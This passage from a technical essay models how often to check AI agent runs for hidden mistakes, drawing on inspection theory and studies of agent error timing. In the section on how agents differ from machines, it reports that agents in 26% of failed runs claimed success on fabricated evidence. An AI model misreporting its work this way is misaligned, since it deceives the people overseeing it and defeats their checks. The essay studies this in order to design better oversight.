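Cerone also tried a defect time spread evenly between 0 and 10, so the hazard of a defect rises over time. With a mean delay of 2 and one inspection before $t^* = 8$, the best time to inspect is 4.9 instead of 4. The stretch after the inspection is then shorter than the one before it, as expected for an ageing machine, but this helps only slightly. The chance of survival is 51.2%, compared with 50.7% for an inspection halfway and 39.6% for no inspection. With four inspections, the best regular interval is 1.66 instead of 1.6, which raises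 the chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points.

Cerone's schedules don't include an inspection at $t^*$ itself, because a defect that hasn't caused a failure by then has done no harm. For most agents, though, a hidden mistake at the end of a run becomes part of the finished work, so the owner also needs a check at the end.

### Dating the mistakes of agents

In an agent run, the defect is the first mistake, the delay time is the period when the mistake stays hidden, and the breakdown is the visible failure. In the billing example, the defect is the agent's assumption about time zones, and the breakdown might be a test failure 30 steps later or a customer complaint after the run is over.

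Delay times are hard to measure in maintenance because usually nobody sees a defect begin. Wang describes how researchers estimate them by asking the repairer how long ago someone could first have noticed the fault and how much longer the repair could have waited, then adding the two answers. Agents leave a complete record of their steps, so an annotator can go back and look for the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues, in *Failure as a Process*, did this for 1,794 runs by 21 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked three moments:

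- the decisive error, which is the one that determined the eventual failure;
- lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course;
- the first observable sign that something was wrong, if there was one.

The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first observable sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the agent had typically gone wrong about a quarter of the way through, but no sign appeared until more than halfway.

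Zhao and colleagues put the delay between the decisive error and the first sign at around ten steps. This seems to be the difference between two medians, which may not be the delay in a typical run. For instance, the medians for the decisive error and lock-in are about five steps apart, yet the median interval between them within a run is one step. That interval also varies widely, from no steps in which to recover before lock-in in 39% of failed runs to more than ten in 239 runs.

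First mistakes cluster early even under a constant hazard, so the early median doesn't mean that agents become safer as a run goes on. Also, the annotators dated decisive errors only in runs that failed.

If delays averaged ten steps and followed an exponential distribution, perfect checks every five steps would catch 79% of mistakes before they became visible. But real checks can be far from perfect. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, since surpassed by newer models, the start of a run and asked whether the run was already past lock-in. When it answered yes, it was right 82% of the time, but it recognised at most 29% of the runs that were past lock-in. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

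As with the driver and the mechanic, whether a mistake is detectable depends on what the inspector can see. When agents had neglected a stated requirement, the monitor caught 3% of cases if it was given only the name of the task, and 22% if it was also given the requirements.

### Where agents differ from machines

Many agent mistakes produce no symptom before the run ends. Zhao and colleagues found that 28% of failed runs contained no observable error signal. The agent may also cover up the problem. In 26% of failed runs, it claimed success based on fabricated evidence, usually starting at or after lock-in.

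For these silent mistakes, the delay time is longer than the rest of the run. The formula for $b(T)$ counts them as breakdowns avoided, although without a check they end up in the finished work. They are closer to the failed standby generator of the classic model. An owner therefore faces both problems. If a mistake will soon become obvious, a check has to come quickly to be useful. A silent mistake can still be caught at the end, but by then the agent may have built a lot of work on it.

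A visible failure can also be useful, because an agent, unlike a machine, can read the error message and correct its mistake. In 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. A short delay gives a machine's owner little time to prevent a breakdown, but it may help an agent's owner because less work depends on the mistake by the time the agent notices it. A short delay doesn't help if the mistake does immediate harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

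The model also assumes that a defect begins at a definite moment. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this assumption on a coding agent. They restarted the agent from many points along each of 47 failed runs, about 330 times per run on average. The share of restarts that succeeded from each point estimated the agent's remaining chance of success there.

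In 17 of the runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the total drop in the chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps. The largest drop came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, which fits the timing that Zhao and colleagues found. A median of six steps later, the agent reached a point after which its chance of success was almost certainly below 15%.

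Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. They tested 95 of the marked steps, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success didn't fall. A human annotator marked steps in some of the same runs. The researchers tested ten of these and found no fall at five. An apparent first mistake may therefore be harmless. The annotators of *Failure as a Process* looked for the error that decided the outcome, which is a better target, but they too relied on reading the record, so it is uncertain when those errors occurred.

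These experiments covered only tasks that the agent solved some of the time, and the method often can't identify the exact step at which a run went wrong. But if most failures are gradual, there will often be no single defect for a check to find. The check would have to assess whether the agent's chance of success has become too low to justify continuing the run.

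## Evidence that agents get worse late in a run

In the classic models, inspections should become more frequent if the hazard rises. An agent has no parts to wear out, but during a run its context grows, its own mistakes accumulate there, and the original instructions end up far behind the latest step. Any of these changes could make the next step more likely to go wrong.

The ideal experiment for planning checks would measure the rate of new errors at each step in runs with no earlier mistakes. Few experiments come close to this. Many compare success rates on whole tasks with different amounts of text in the context. Others count every wrong step, including those that only result from an earlier error.

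### The same task in a longer context

The simplest way to test the effect of context length is to keep the task the same and add text. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) did this with agent tasks, and most of the agents performed worse as the context grew. The performance of models that can accept a million tokens had already declined severely at 100,000.

*AgentLongBench* (2026) found a later decline and large differences between models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash started well but dropped off beyond 256,000 tokens, and at a million they scored below 30 and 40 respectively. Grok 4.1, which came out later in 2025, still scored above 50 at two million. DeepSeek-V3.2, from about the same time as Grok 4.1, started lower and scored almost nothing by a million tokens, so newer models did not always do better. The decline was worst in tasks that required exact positions in long machine-generated logs,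 where approximate answers got no credit. All these models have newer successors, which may hold up for longer.

Part of the explanation may be that models check their own work less when the context is long. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models the same mathematics problems with and without a long input. With the long input, the models reasoned more briefly and started fewer self-checks. The researchers then added an instruction to check everything again at the end of the reasoning produced with the long input. The answers improved, and they improved more when the researchers also removed the long input. If agents also check less as their context fills up, outside checks would have more errors to catch.

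These experiments measure success on a whole task against the number of tokens in the context. They don't give a hazard per step, and they provide little evidence about agents whose harness keeps the context short.

In software work, longer context seems to explain less of the decline. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on repair tasks of different depths, where a deeper task needs more repairs that depend on one another. Scores fell with depth. Deeper tasks usually had longer contexts, but most of that growth came by depth 4, and scores kept falling after that. Scores also fell with depth among runs with similar context lengths. Within a single task, runs with longer prompts did slightly better, if anything (correlation +0.11).

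In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. Nine models, most from 2024, worked through synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 operations, such as keeping account balances or editing a string. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history in context and by about 50% with a shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and that long context doesn't. However, the shortened history also left out the agent's earlier reasoning, so the result may only show that agents do worse without it.

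Mittal also reports that in long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of the steps to 44% in the last third. This modest decline includes steps that went wrong because of an earlier error. The same data also contain evidence against ageing. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant-hazard curve best described success at different lengths.

### A hazard measured over 400 steps

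*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) comes closest to the ideal experiment. Serval tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The model received 400 records one at a time, each with a short code, two numbers and a random token. For each record, it had to write how many records it had received so far, repeat the code in capitals, add the numbers and copy the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its context. Serval did 20 runs on each of two machines.

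On the first machine, the hazard of a mistake about duplicates was 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps and 1.1% in the next 200, a sixfold rise. The figures were almost the same on the second machine. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. The error rate for handling the current record stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although the data don't rule out a doubling.

Duplicate errors rose as the task got harder, so the rise doesn't show that the model got worse at the same task. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. Most of the later errors were of two other kinds. After step 200, the model missed 28 of 160 duplicates whose codes had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, gaps that can't occur near the start of a run. With many more codes to confuse with one another, it also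 reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in 3,740 steps after step 200, compared with once in 3,860 steps before it.

A rising hazard is an equally good reason to check more often whether the work is getting harder or the agent is getting worse. But the cause affects which runs to worry about. In the billing example, the late steps would be risky in this way if they depended on details of files the agent read at the start, but this experiment gives little reason to expect ageing if each step needed only the current file.

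Serval also measured the hazard using only steps with no earlier error of any kind, which removes the influence of past mistakes. The hazard still rose from 0.11% to 1.3% on the first machine, but these figures are based on only eight errors. After step 173, the hazard was 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.16% for the 14-billion model and 0.05% for the 32-billion model in the same family. The two larger models made too few errors to show whether their hazard rose.

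The context in these runs never exceeded 24,401 tokens, far below the lengths at which the padded tasks went wrong, but extra text still caused errors. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on each machine, typically at about step 114 on one machine. In 200-step runs with the irrelevant text, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder of the correct count before each record, and in none of 20 with one. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. It restored the correct count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, and in 4 of those 8 the count later went wrong again.

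### Models that read their own mistakes

A language model is more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this effect self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. It arises because a model learns by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so that only execution can fail. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. This measure excludes errors carried over from earlier turns, so it is close to a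 rate of new errors per turn.

The tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect in the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, which implies an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on, though more slowly for the larger models.

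This decline could come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start because of the context's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

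Model size helped with the first effect but not the second. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they still got worse as the history filled with errors.

Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in this task. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh, and its reasoning doesn't refer to its previous answers. Asking models to verify their previous total worked less well. It helped Gemma models at first but used up their context sooner, and it did little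 for Qwen3 in reasoning mode. Removing old turns from the context helped, as a context reset would.

Reasoning models could also sustain far longer calculations. In a separate test, each model received many words at once and had to add up all their numbers. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the hazard was constant, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.01% per addition.

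It is harder to tell how common self-conditioning is in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks, looking for cases in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. An agent might also repeat a failed action because it doesn't know what else to do.

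Later experiments on newer models have produced mixed evidence. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by giving them a history with a wrong answer and then asking the same question again. Performance fell by 38% on spatial reasoning and 40% on coding. In smaller models, it fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Gemini could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, so a little reasoning may not be enough to prevent the effect. This isn't a direct replication, because repeating a wrong answer to the same question differs from making a new mistake in the next step.

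Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on a task closer to an agent's work, in which the agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. They stopped 319 runs by two other models after a wrong entry and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from the same state. With the record untouched, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 got 50% of the next few entries right. Accuracy dropped to 44% when the record was rewritten to show a correct entry, which suggests that reading past mistakes wasn't the main problem. When the mistake was left visible and a note pointed it out, accuracy rose to 66%, compared with 51% with an uninformative note.

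The grid still contained the wrong entry, and in 272 of the 319 cases that entry counted towards the result. An agent whose record shows the correct value has no reason to fix the grid. The experiment therefore doesn't refute self-conditioning, but it suggests that, for these models, what they learn from seeing a mistake can outweigh any harm from reading it.

Self-conditioning also has limited relevance to inspection schedules, because it can't make the first mistake more likely. Until that mistake happens, the model has nothing to imitate, so as far as this mechanism goes, an agent with a clean record is as safe at step 150 as at step 5. One exception is a record full of small slips, such as mistyped commands that the agent has already corrected. These do no harm by themselves and wouldn't count as failures in a check, but they might make a serious mistake more likely.

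### Losing sight of the goal

An agent can carry out each step correctly and still drift from what its owner wanted. Arike and colleagues studied this goal drift in 2025 by giving agents competing objectives. As Serval notes, they measured it for whole runs, so their results don't show how the hazard changes within a run.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a 2025 experiment with web agents. The agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task came inside a longer history of interaction, even though the information they needed was still in the context. In most of the failures, the agents lost track of the original objective and got stuck in repetitive loops. This is the largest effect of any experiment here, but it also compares whole tasks.

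Agents can also lose information suddenly, when the harness summarises the context. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which a configuration error made 98.3% of full summaries fail, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They began to repeat work they had already finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Such an agent may work normally before a summary, and the risk starts when the summary occurs, whichever step that is.

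In *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 agents running current models, all with the same harness, played a shared survival game for seven hours. One task was to build a house from 37 pieces, and gathering and carrying the materials takes hundreds of actions. The house-building guide also explains how to fit a door lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone. Five agents finished all 37 pieces. Three of them then fitted the lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities without fitting it.

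Lin and colleagues suggest that the game's progress counter kept the agents focused on the 37 pieces, and that they treated the house as complete once it reached 37. The lock had no counter. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested whether the two agents would have fitted the lock if the guide had been fresh in their context. They may also have considered the lock unimportant. Five houses from a single session are too few to estimate how often such omissions occur. If the explanation is right, though, the risk arose at a recognisable point, when the main part of the job appeared to be finished. A check against the original instructions at that point would have found the omission.

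### Very long simulations

Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents in very long runs, where any steady decline should be easiest to see. An agent manages a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. In those runs, the agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got into strange loops that had little to do with the business, and they rarely recovered.

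These collapses didn't coincide with the context filling up, so an owner who monitored only how full the context was would have had no warning. They also don't establish that the hazard of collapse rises during a run, because Vending-Bench doesn't report the hazard per step. Over many thousands of steps, even a small constant hazard is likely to cause a collapse eventually, and often late in the run.

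*ASIWorld* is shorter but uses much newer models, and it shows no general decline over seven hours. The strongest agents progressed slowly at first, while they read the guides and debugged scripts to control their characters. Once a script worked, they advanced quickly. Two Claude models kept progressing through the game's dungeons for hours and defeated some of its hardest opponents. The less successful agents mostly plateaued early. Because scripts carried out much of the activity, an agent could perform thousands of actions while making far fewer decisions, so the number of actions is a poor measure of its ageing.

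### Survival analyses of conversations

Two projects have applied survival analysis to language models, but both tested the models under some kind of pressure rather than on ordinary work.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the agent could wait 20 steps and get two marshmallows or take one early, which counted as failure. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, 6.2% failed at the first step and 17.6% failed in total. The hazard over the remaining 19 steps therefore averaged only about 0.7% per step, well below the first step's 6.2%. The pressure to take the marshmallow early came mainly from the role the researchers assigned. Agents playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of failing at a given step as agents playing an adult.

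How the hazard changed during a run depended on the model. It stayed nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start. The late peaks are weak evidence that agents get worse late in a run, because the summary figures for when failures happened are inconsistent. The median is about step 17, but the average survival time is so short that nearly all failures would have to come at the start.

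Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied conversations in which a model first answers a question correctly and then faces up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. Li and colleagues measured time in turns and counted a failure when the model abandoned the correct answer. They conclude from the fit of their statistical models that the hazard accelerates, but they don't report the hazard for each turn or the Weibull shape parameter.

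In their test set of 140 conversations, 88 failed, at turn 5.7 on average. If the hazard had been constant, 88 failures in eight turns would have come at roughly turn 3.9 on average. The actual failures came later, which fits a rising hazard. But a model that gives in after repeated contradiction may be responding to the pressure rather than to the length of the conversation, and an agent working alone on a program has nobody contradicting it at every step.

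Li and colleagues also found that a model was much more likely to fail when a prompt differed sharply in meaning from the one before. But all the challenges came from eight fixed templates, so the size of that difference partly reflects which kind of challenge came next. The model appeared less likely to fail when the total change over a conversation was larger, but this may be because longer conversations tend to accumulate more change.

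### What a scheduler could use

Serval's duplicate errors are the only errors here whose hazard rate can be used directly in an inspection model. For a sixfold rise, the square-root rule calls for about 2.4 times as many checks per step after step 200 as before it. In the classic model, if inspections are frequent, the best evenly spaced schedule for those 400 steps would have an expected loss about 10% higher than this schedule. The sixfold rise is a favourable case for checking more often late in a run, because it comes from a small model without reasoning and from the only one of three skills that clearly deteriorated.

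It isn't clear whether the rise was gradual or sudden. Part of it follows from the design, because duplicates from 150 and 300 steps back can't occur before steps 150 and 300. The effects of longer context look more gradual, while a failed summary or a collapse in Vending-Bench can change a run's chances of success within a few steps.

The point where decline begins is even harder to use. Depending on the model and the test, decline had set in by 100,000 tokens, began after 256,000, or still left scores at 50 or above at two million. To tighten checks at the right time, an owner would have to measure this point for their own model, harness and type of task, and measure it again after changing any of them. Some risks have markers that are easier to recognise than a step number. The harness records when it summarises the context, and an agent usually says when it thinks it has finished.

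## The case for evenly spaced checks

The simplest hypothesis about agents is that their error rate stays constant throughout a run. An owner who believes this has no reason to check more often late in a run than early on.

### A half-life for each agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued for a constant hazard using METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Agents succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. Ord proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of this human time, so its success rate declines exponentially with the length of the task:

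$$S(t) = 2^{-t/t_{50}}.$$

Here $t_{50}$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord calls this the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord explains this by saying that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

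If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about 32% of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated a half-life of 59 minutes, which implies 19 minutes for 80% success. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord also drew exponential curves through the results of six agents. Overall, these one-parameter curves fitted about as well as METR's, which have two adjustable parameters. But Ord made no formal statistical comparison and called the evidence merely suggestive.

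Human success rates didn't fit a constant hazard. About half of people succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord noted that pooling people of different ability could cause this, and that pooling easy and hard tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

After a Weibull reanalysis of the data, Ord changed position and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls during a task. But Zhao has since proved that many curves of this kind could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard and differ only in difficulty. METR's curves therefore neither establish nor refute the half-life hypothesis.

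### Why equal gaps are best

Suppose the hazard is constant, checks are perfect, and each failed check sends the agent back to the last one it passed. After every passed check, the agent's work so far is correct and it faces the same hazard as at the start. In the notation of the opening section, with an error rate of $p$ per step and a check that takes as much work as $c$ steps, completing a segment of $m$ steps takes as much work as $(m+c)(1-p)^{-m}$ steps on average.

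The expected rework rises ever more steeply with the segment length $m$, because a longer segment is more likely to fail and takes more work to redo. Equal gaps are therefore best for any given number of checks, as they are for Cerone's machine that has to survive until a fixed date.

The order of the gaps doesn't change the expected amount of work. In the three schedules for the billing agent, the error rate is 2% per step and each check takes as much work as five steps. Five gaps of 20 steps require an expected 187 units of work. Gaps of 5, 7, 13, 25 and 50 steps require 249, in that order or in reverse. The 50-step gap accounts for 151 of those units wherever it comes in the run.

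Checks should be evenly spaced in whichever measure of time makes the hazard constant. If Ord's original hypothesis is right, that measure is the time a person would take to do the same work. Suppose an agent's first 20 steps would take a person five minutes and its next 20 would take an hour. The second 20 steps then need more checks, even though the agent's hazard per minute of human work hasn't risen.

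### From crashed computers to mistaken agents

Computer engineers faced a similar problem long before there were AI agents. In 1974, J. W. Young worked out how often a computer should save its state during a long calculation. Each save takes a time $\delta$, and the computer crashes once every $M$ hours on average. A crash destroys all the work since the last save, which on average is half an interval. With an interval of $T$, the share of time lost is roughly

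$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}.$$

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives $T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$. This is the square-root rule for machine inspections with a constant hazard of $1/M$.

Engineers who train language models still use Young's rule. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies it to a training run on 504 graphics processors. Failures were 56 hours apart on average, and each save took 18 to 32 seconds. In the early phases, the engineers saved about a third as often as the rule recommends and lost 2–3% of the time to failures. They later shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, which was still 1.4 times the optimum. Saves and failures together then took up 1.82% of the time, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

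Unlike a crash, an agent's mistake may stay hidden until the next check. The agent then has to redo the whole interval, whereas a crash loses half an interval on average. The loss per step is roughly $c/m + pm$, so the best interval is about $\sqrt{c/p}$, shorter than Young's by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

Zhao and colleagues, in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the exact best interval from their cost formula, $T(m) = \frac{n}{m}(m+c)(1-p)^{-m}$. The logarithm of $T(m)/n$ is $\ln(1+c/m) + \beta m$, with $\beta = -\ln(1-p)$. Its slope is zero when $m(m+c) = c/\beta$, so the best interval is

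$$m^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{4c}{\beta}} - c\right).$$

If this isn't a whole number, the best whole number is the one just below or just above it. The table shows results for a check that costs 0.874 times as much as a step, the ratio that Zhao and colleagues measured for a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra.

| Error rate per step | Best interval $m^*$ | Expected cost per step at the best whole number |
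|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.1 | 1.06 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 1.20 |
| 4.9% | 3.8 | 1.49 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 1.77 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.25 |

The formula also works when time is measured as Ord measures it, by how long a human would take to do the work. For an agent with a half-life of 59 human-minutes, and a check equivalent to five minutes of work, the best interval is 18 minutes. If the half-life were ten times as long, the best interval would be 63 minutes, only about 3.5 times as long.

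### Forecasts for GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplied a number of up to 16 digits by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits of the result. It made a mistake in 4.9% of steps on a set of calibration chains.

The researchers made their forecasts before running new chains. They predicted that 44.8% of chains would finish correctly without any checks, and 51 out of 100 did. They also predicted that a segment would need an average of 1.05 attempts to pass if it was one step long, 1.22 if it was four steps and 2.23 if it was all sixteen. The measured averages were 1.05, 1.21 and 2.08.

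They then tested several policies on 100 further chains each, looking for the one with the lowest average cost that failed on at most 10% of chains. The alternatives to rollback included running without checks, taking a vote among repeated answers, and checking every step. With $p$ at 4.9% and $c$ at 0.874, $m^*$ is about 3.8, and the researchers' selection rule chose a check every four steps. That policy failed on one chain in 100 and had the lowest average cost of those that met the limit. It averaged 25.2 units, exactly as forecast and slightly above the 23.8 that the formula alone gives.

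A program checked each segment in this comparison by computing the correct result directly. Few agent tasks have such a reliable check, so the experiment tests the arithmetic of rollback better than it tests checking in practice.

Error rates varied within these chains, but that didn't make the forecasts inaccurate. The variation is also no reason to space checks unevenly, because a difficult number can come up anywhere in a chain. Uneven spacing is useful only if the owner can predict which part of the run will be risky.

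Zhao and colleagues also prove bounds on the expected cost of an even schedule when the hazard varies. If the hazard always stays between 3% and 7%, whatever has happened so far, the expected cost lies between the formula's values for 3% and 7%, even if the errors aren't independent. For a 16-step chain with a check every four steps, the range is 22.0 to 26.1 units. No schedule can have an expected cost below 21.9 units if the hazard never falls below 3%, so this one is at most 19% above the best possible, wherever the risky steps come. With a single check at the end, the range is 27.5 to 53.9 units.

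### Checks that take longer for longer segments

The square-root law depends on each check taking a fixed amount of time, regardless of how many steps it covers. A test suite may meet this condition, but a reviewer who reads the record of each step needs longer for a longer segment. If the time a check takes is purely proportional to the number of steps, waiting saves no checking time and increases the loss from each failure, so the owner should check every step.

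Many checks take a fixed effort plus some effort for each step reviewed. Suppose a reviewer needs the equivalent of five steps to understand the task and half a step to read each step of the record. Zhao and colleagues show that the formula still works if the fixed effort is divided by one plus the effort per step, which here turns 5 into 3.3. With an error rate of 2%, the best interval falls from 13 steps to 11, and the checks should still be evenly spaced.

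An owner can also combine two kinds of check. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the agent makes a mistake in 5% of steps. An imperfect check takes a fifth as much work as a step, passes 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of correct ones. A perfect check takes as much work as two steps. Running only the perfect check, about every five steps, takes 1.81 units of work per step. Running only the imperfect check, twice on every step, takes 1.63 units and still lets some mistakes through. Running the imperfect check once after each step and the perfect check every 51 steps takes 1.41 units and leaves no mistakes in the finished work.

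### Tracing failures to their source

Another argument for even spacing doesn't depend on the hazard. *The Critical Horizon* considers someone who studies many runs to learn which steps cause failures. An early mistake affects later steps, but its effect weakens as other things influence the work. The paper measures the difference between the consequences of a good and a bad version of a step, and assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of that difference. After $d$ steps, at most $\eta^d$ of it remains, so the minimum number of runs needed to detect it grows in proportion to $\eta^{-d}$.

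A check in the middle of a run reduces the number of steps this information has to pass through. The hardest step to judge is the first in the longest gap between checks, so the worst case depends only on the length of that gap. Even spacing makes the longest gap as short as possible. If each step preserves 90% of the difference, lengthening the longest gap from 20 steps to 50 multiplies the minimum number of runs by 24.

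In simulations with 20 steps and three intermediate checks, spacing the checks evenly reduced the worst-case error by 40–47% compared with concentrating them at the start or end, or placing them at random.

If some steps lose more information than others, checks should be spaced by information lost rather than by number of steps. *The Critical Horizon* proves that, for a given limit on the information lost between checks, placing each check as late as the limit allows requires the fewest checks. Checks end up closer together where information fades fastest. In the paper's example of a customer's 50 contacts with a company, the early contacts lose the most information, so the only intermediate check comes early.

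These results help an owner who wants to improve an agent by studying its past failures. They don't show how to save the most work in the current run, because that also depends on how likely mistakes are and how much damage they do.

### One number to estimate

An owner who spaces checks evenly has to estimate only the error rate per step and the resources each check uses. The owner can estimate the error rate from the check results. If 18% of four-step segments fail, the error rate is just under 5% per step. When a new model makes a quarter as many mistakes, the owner can roughly double the interval between checks.

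As with machine inspections, a rough estimate is good enough. In the training run on 504 processors, an interval 1.4 times the optimum left losses only 6% above the minimum.

An uneven schedule requires an estimate of the hazard at every stage of a run, which takes far more data than the eight errors behind Serval's estimate for one machine.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied people who supervise agents. They used each step's chance of success and the time needed to confirm, diagnose and redo it to calculate the best times to ask for confirmation. In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85–90%. The resulting schedule is uneven, with a check at step 1 and then after steps 2, 3 and 5.

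Zhou and colleagues then tested intermediate checks with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. With intermediate checks, tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The study didn't compare these checks with evenly spaced ones, so it doesn't show whether the extra estimates were worth making.

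### Would a longer task show ageing?

Sixteen calculations are a weak test of whether an agent's error rate rises during a run. Each step needs only the current number, so the model has little information to lose or mix up. Serval also found no clear rise in work of this kind. The accurate forecasts for arithmetic are therefore good evidence for the rollback formula, but they are little guide to the hazard late in a long programming task.

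*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tests whether the error rate stays constant on longer tasks, using 23,392 attempts by ten models at tasks in four length classes. It concludes that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts. The average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off, whereas a constant or rising hazard would have kept lowering it. One model, DeepSeek V3, failed early in 2% of its attempts at short tasks and 11% of its attempts at very long ones. The paper attributes this to errors that lead to further errors, but the classes contain different tasks, and the longer ones may have been harder from the start.

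Errors tend to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al.) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Under rollback, clustering matters less than it seems, because one mistake already forces the agent to redo the segment and a second adds no more work. It matters more if the record of the failed attempt stays in the context and affects the next one, because the formula uses the same chance of success for every attempt.

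Even spacing can also be right for an agent whose hazard rises during a run. If the hazard rises because the context fills up, and the harness resets the context at every check, each segment starts with the same low hazard. The rise within each segment makes long gaps riskier, so the best gaps are shorter but still equal. This works only if the agent doesn't need what the reset removes. If step 90 depends on details of a file the agent read at step 5, clearing the context may cause the kind of mistake the check is meant to catch.

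## The case for checking most at the start

An agent may be most likely to make mistakes early in a run, while it is still working out what the task requires and how its environment is set up. If so, the hazard falls as the run goes on, which favours putting more checks near the start. Even if the hazard stays constant, early checks are more valuable because an early mistake can spoil more of the remaining work.

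### A hazard that falls

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to the METR results that Ord had described with a constant hazard. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which implies a falling hazard. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameters were no different from those of weaker models. Hamilton argues that the human figure is low because people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later.

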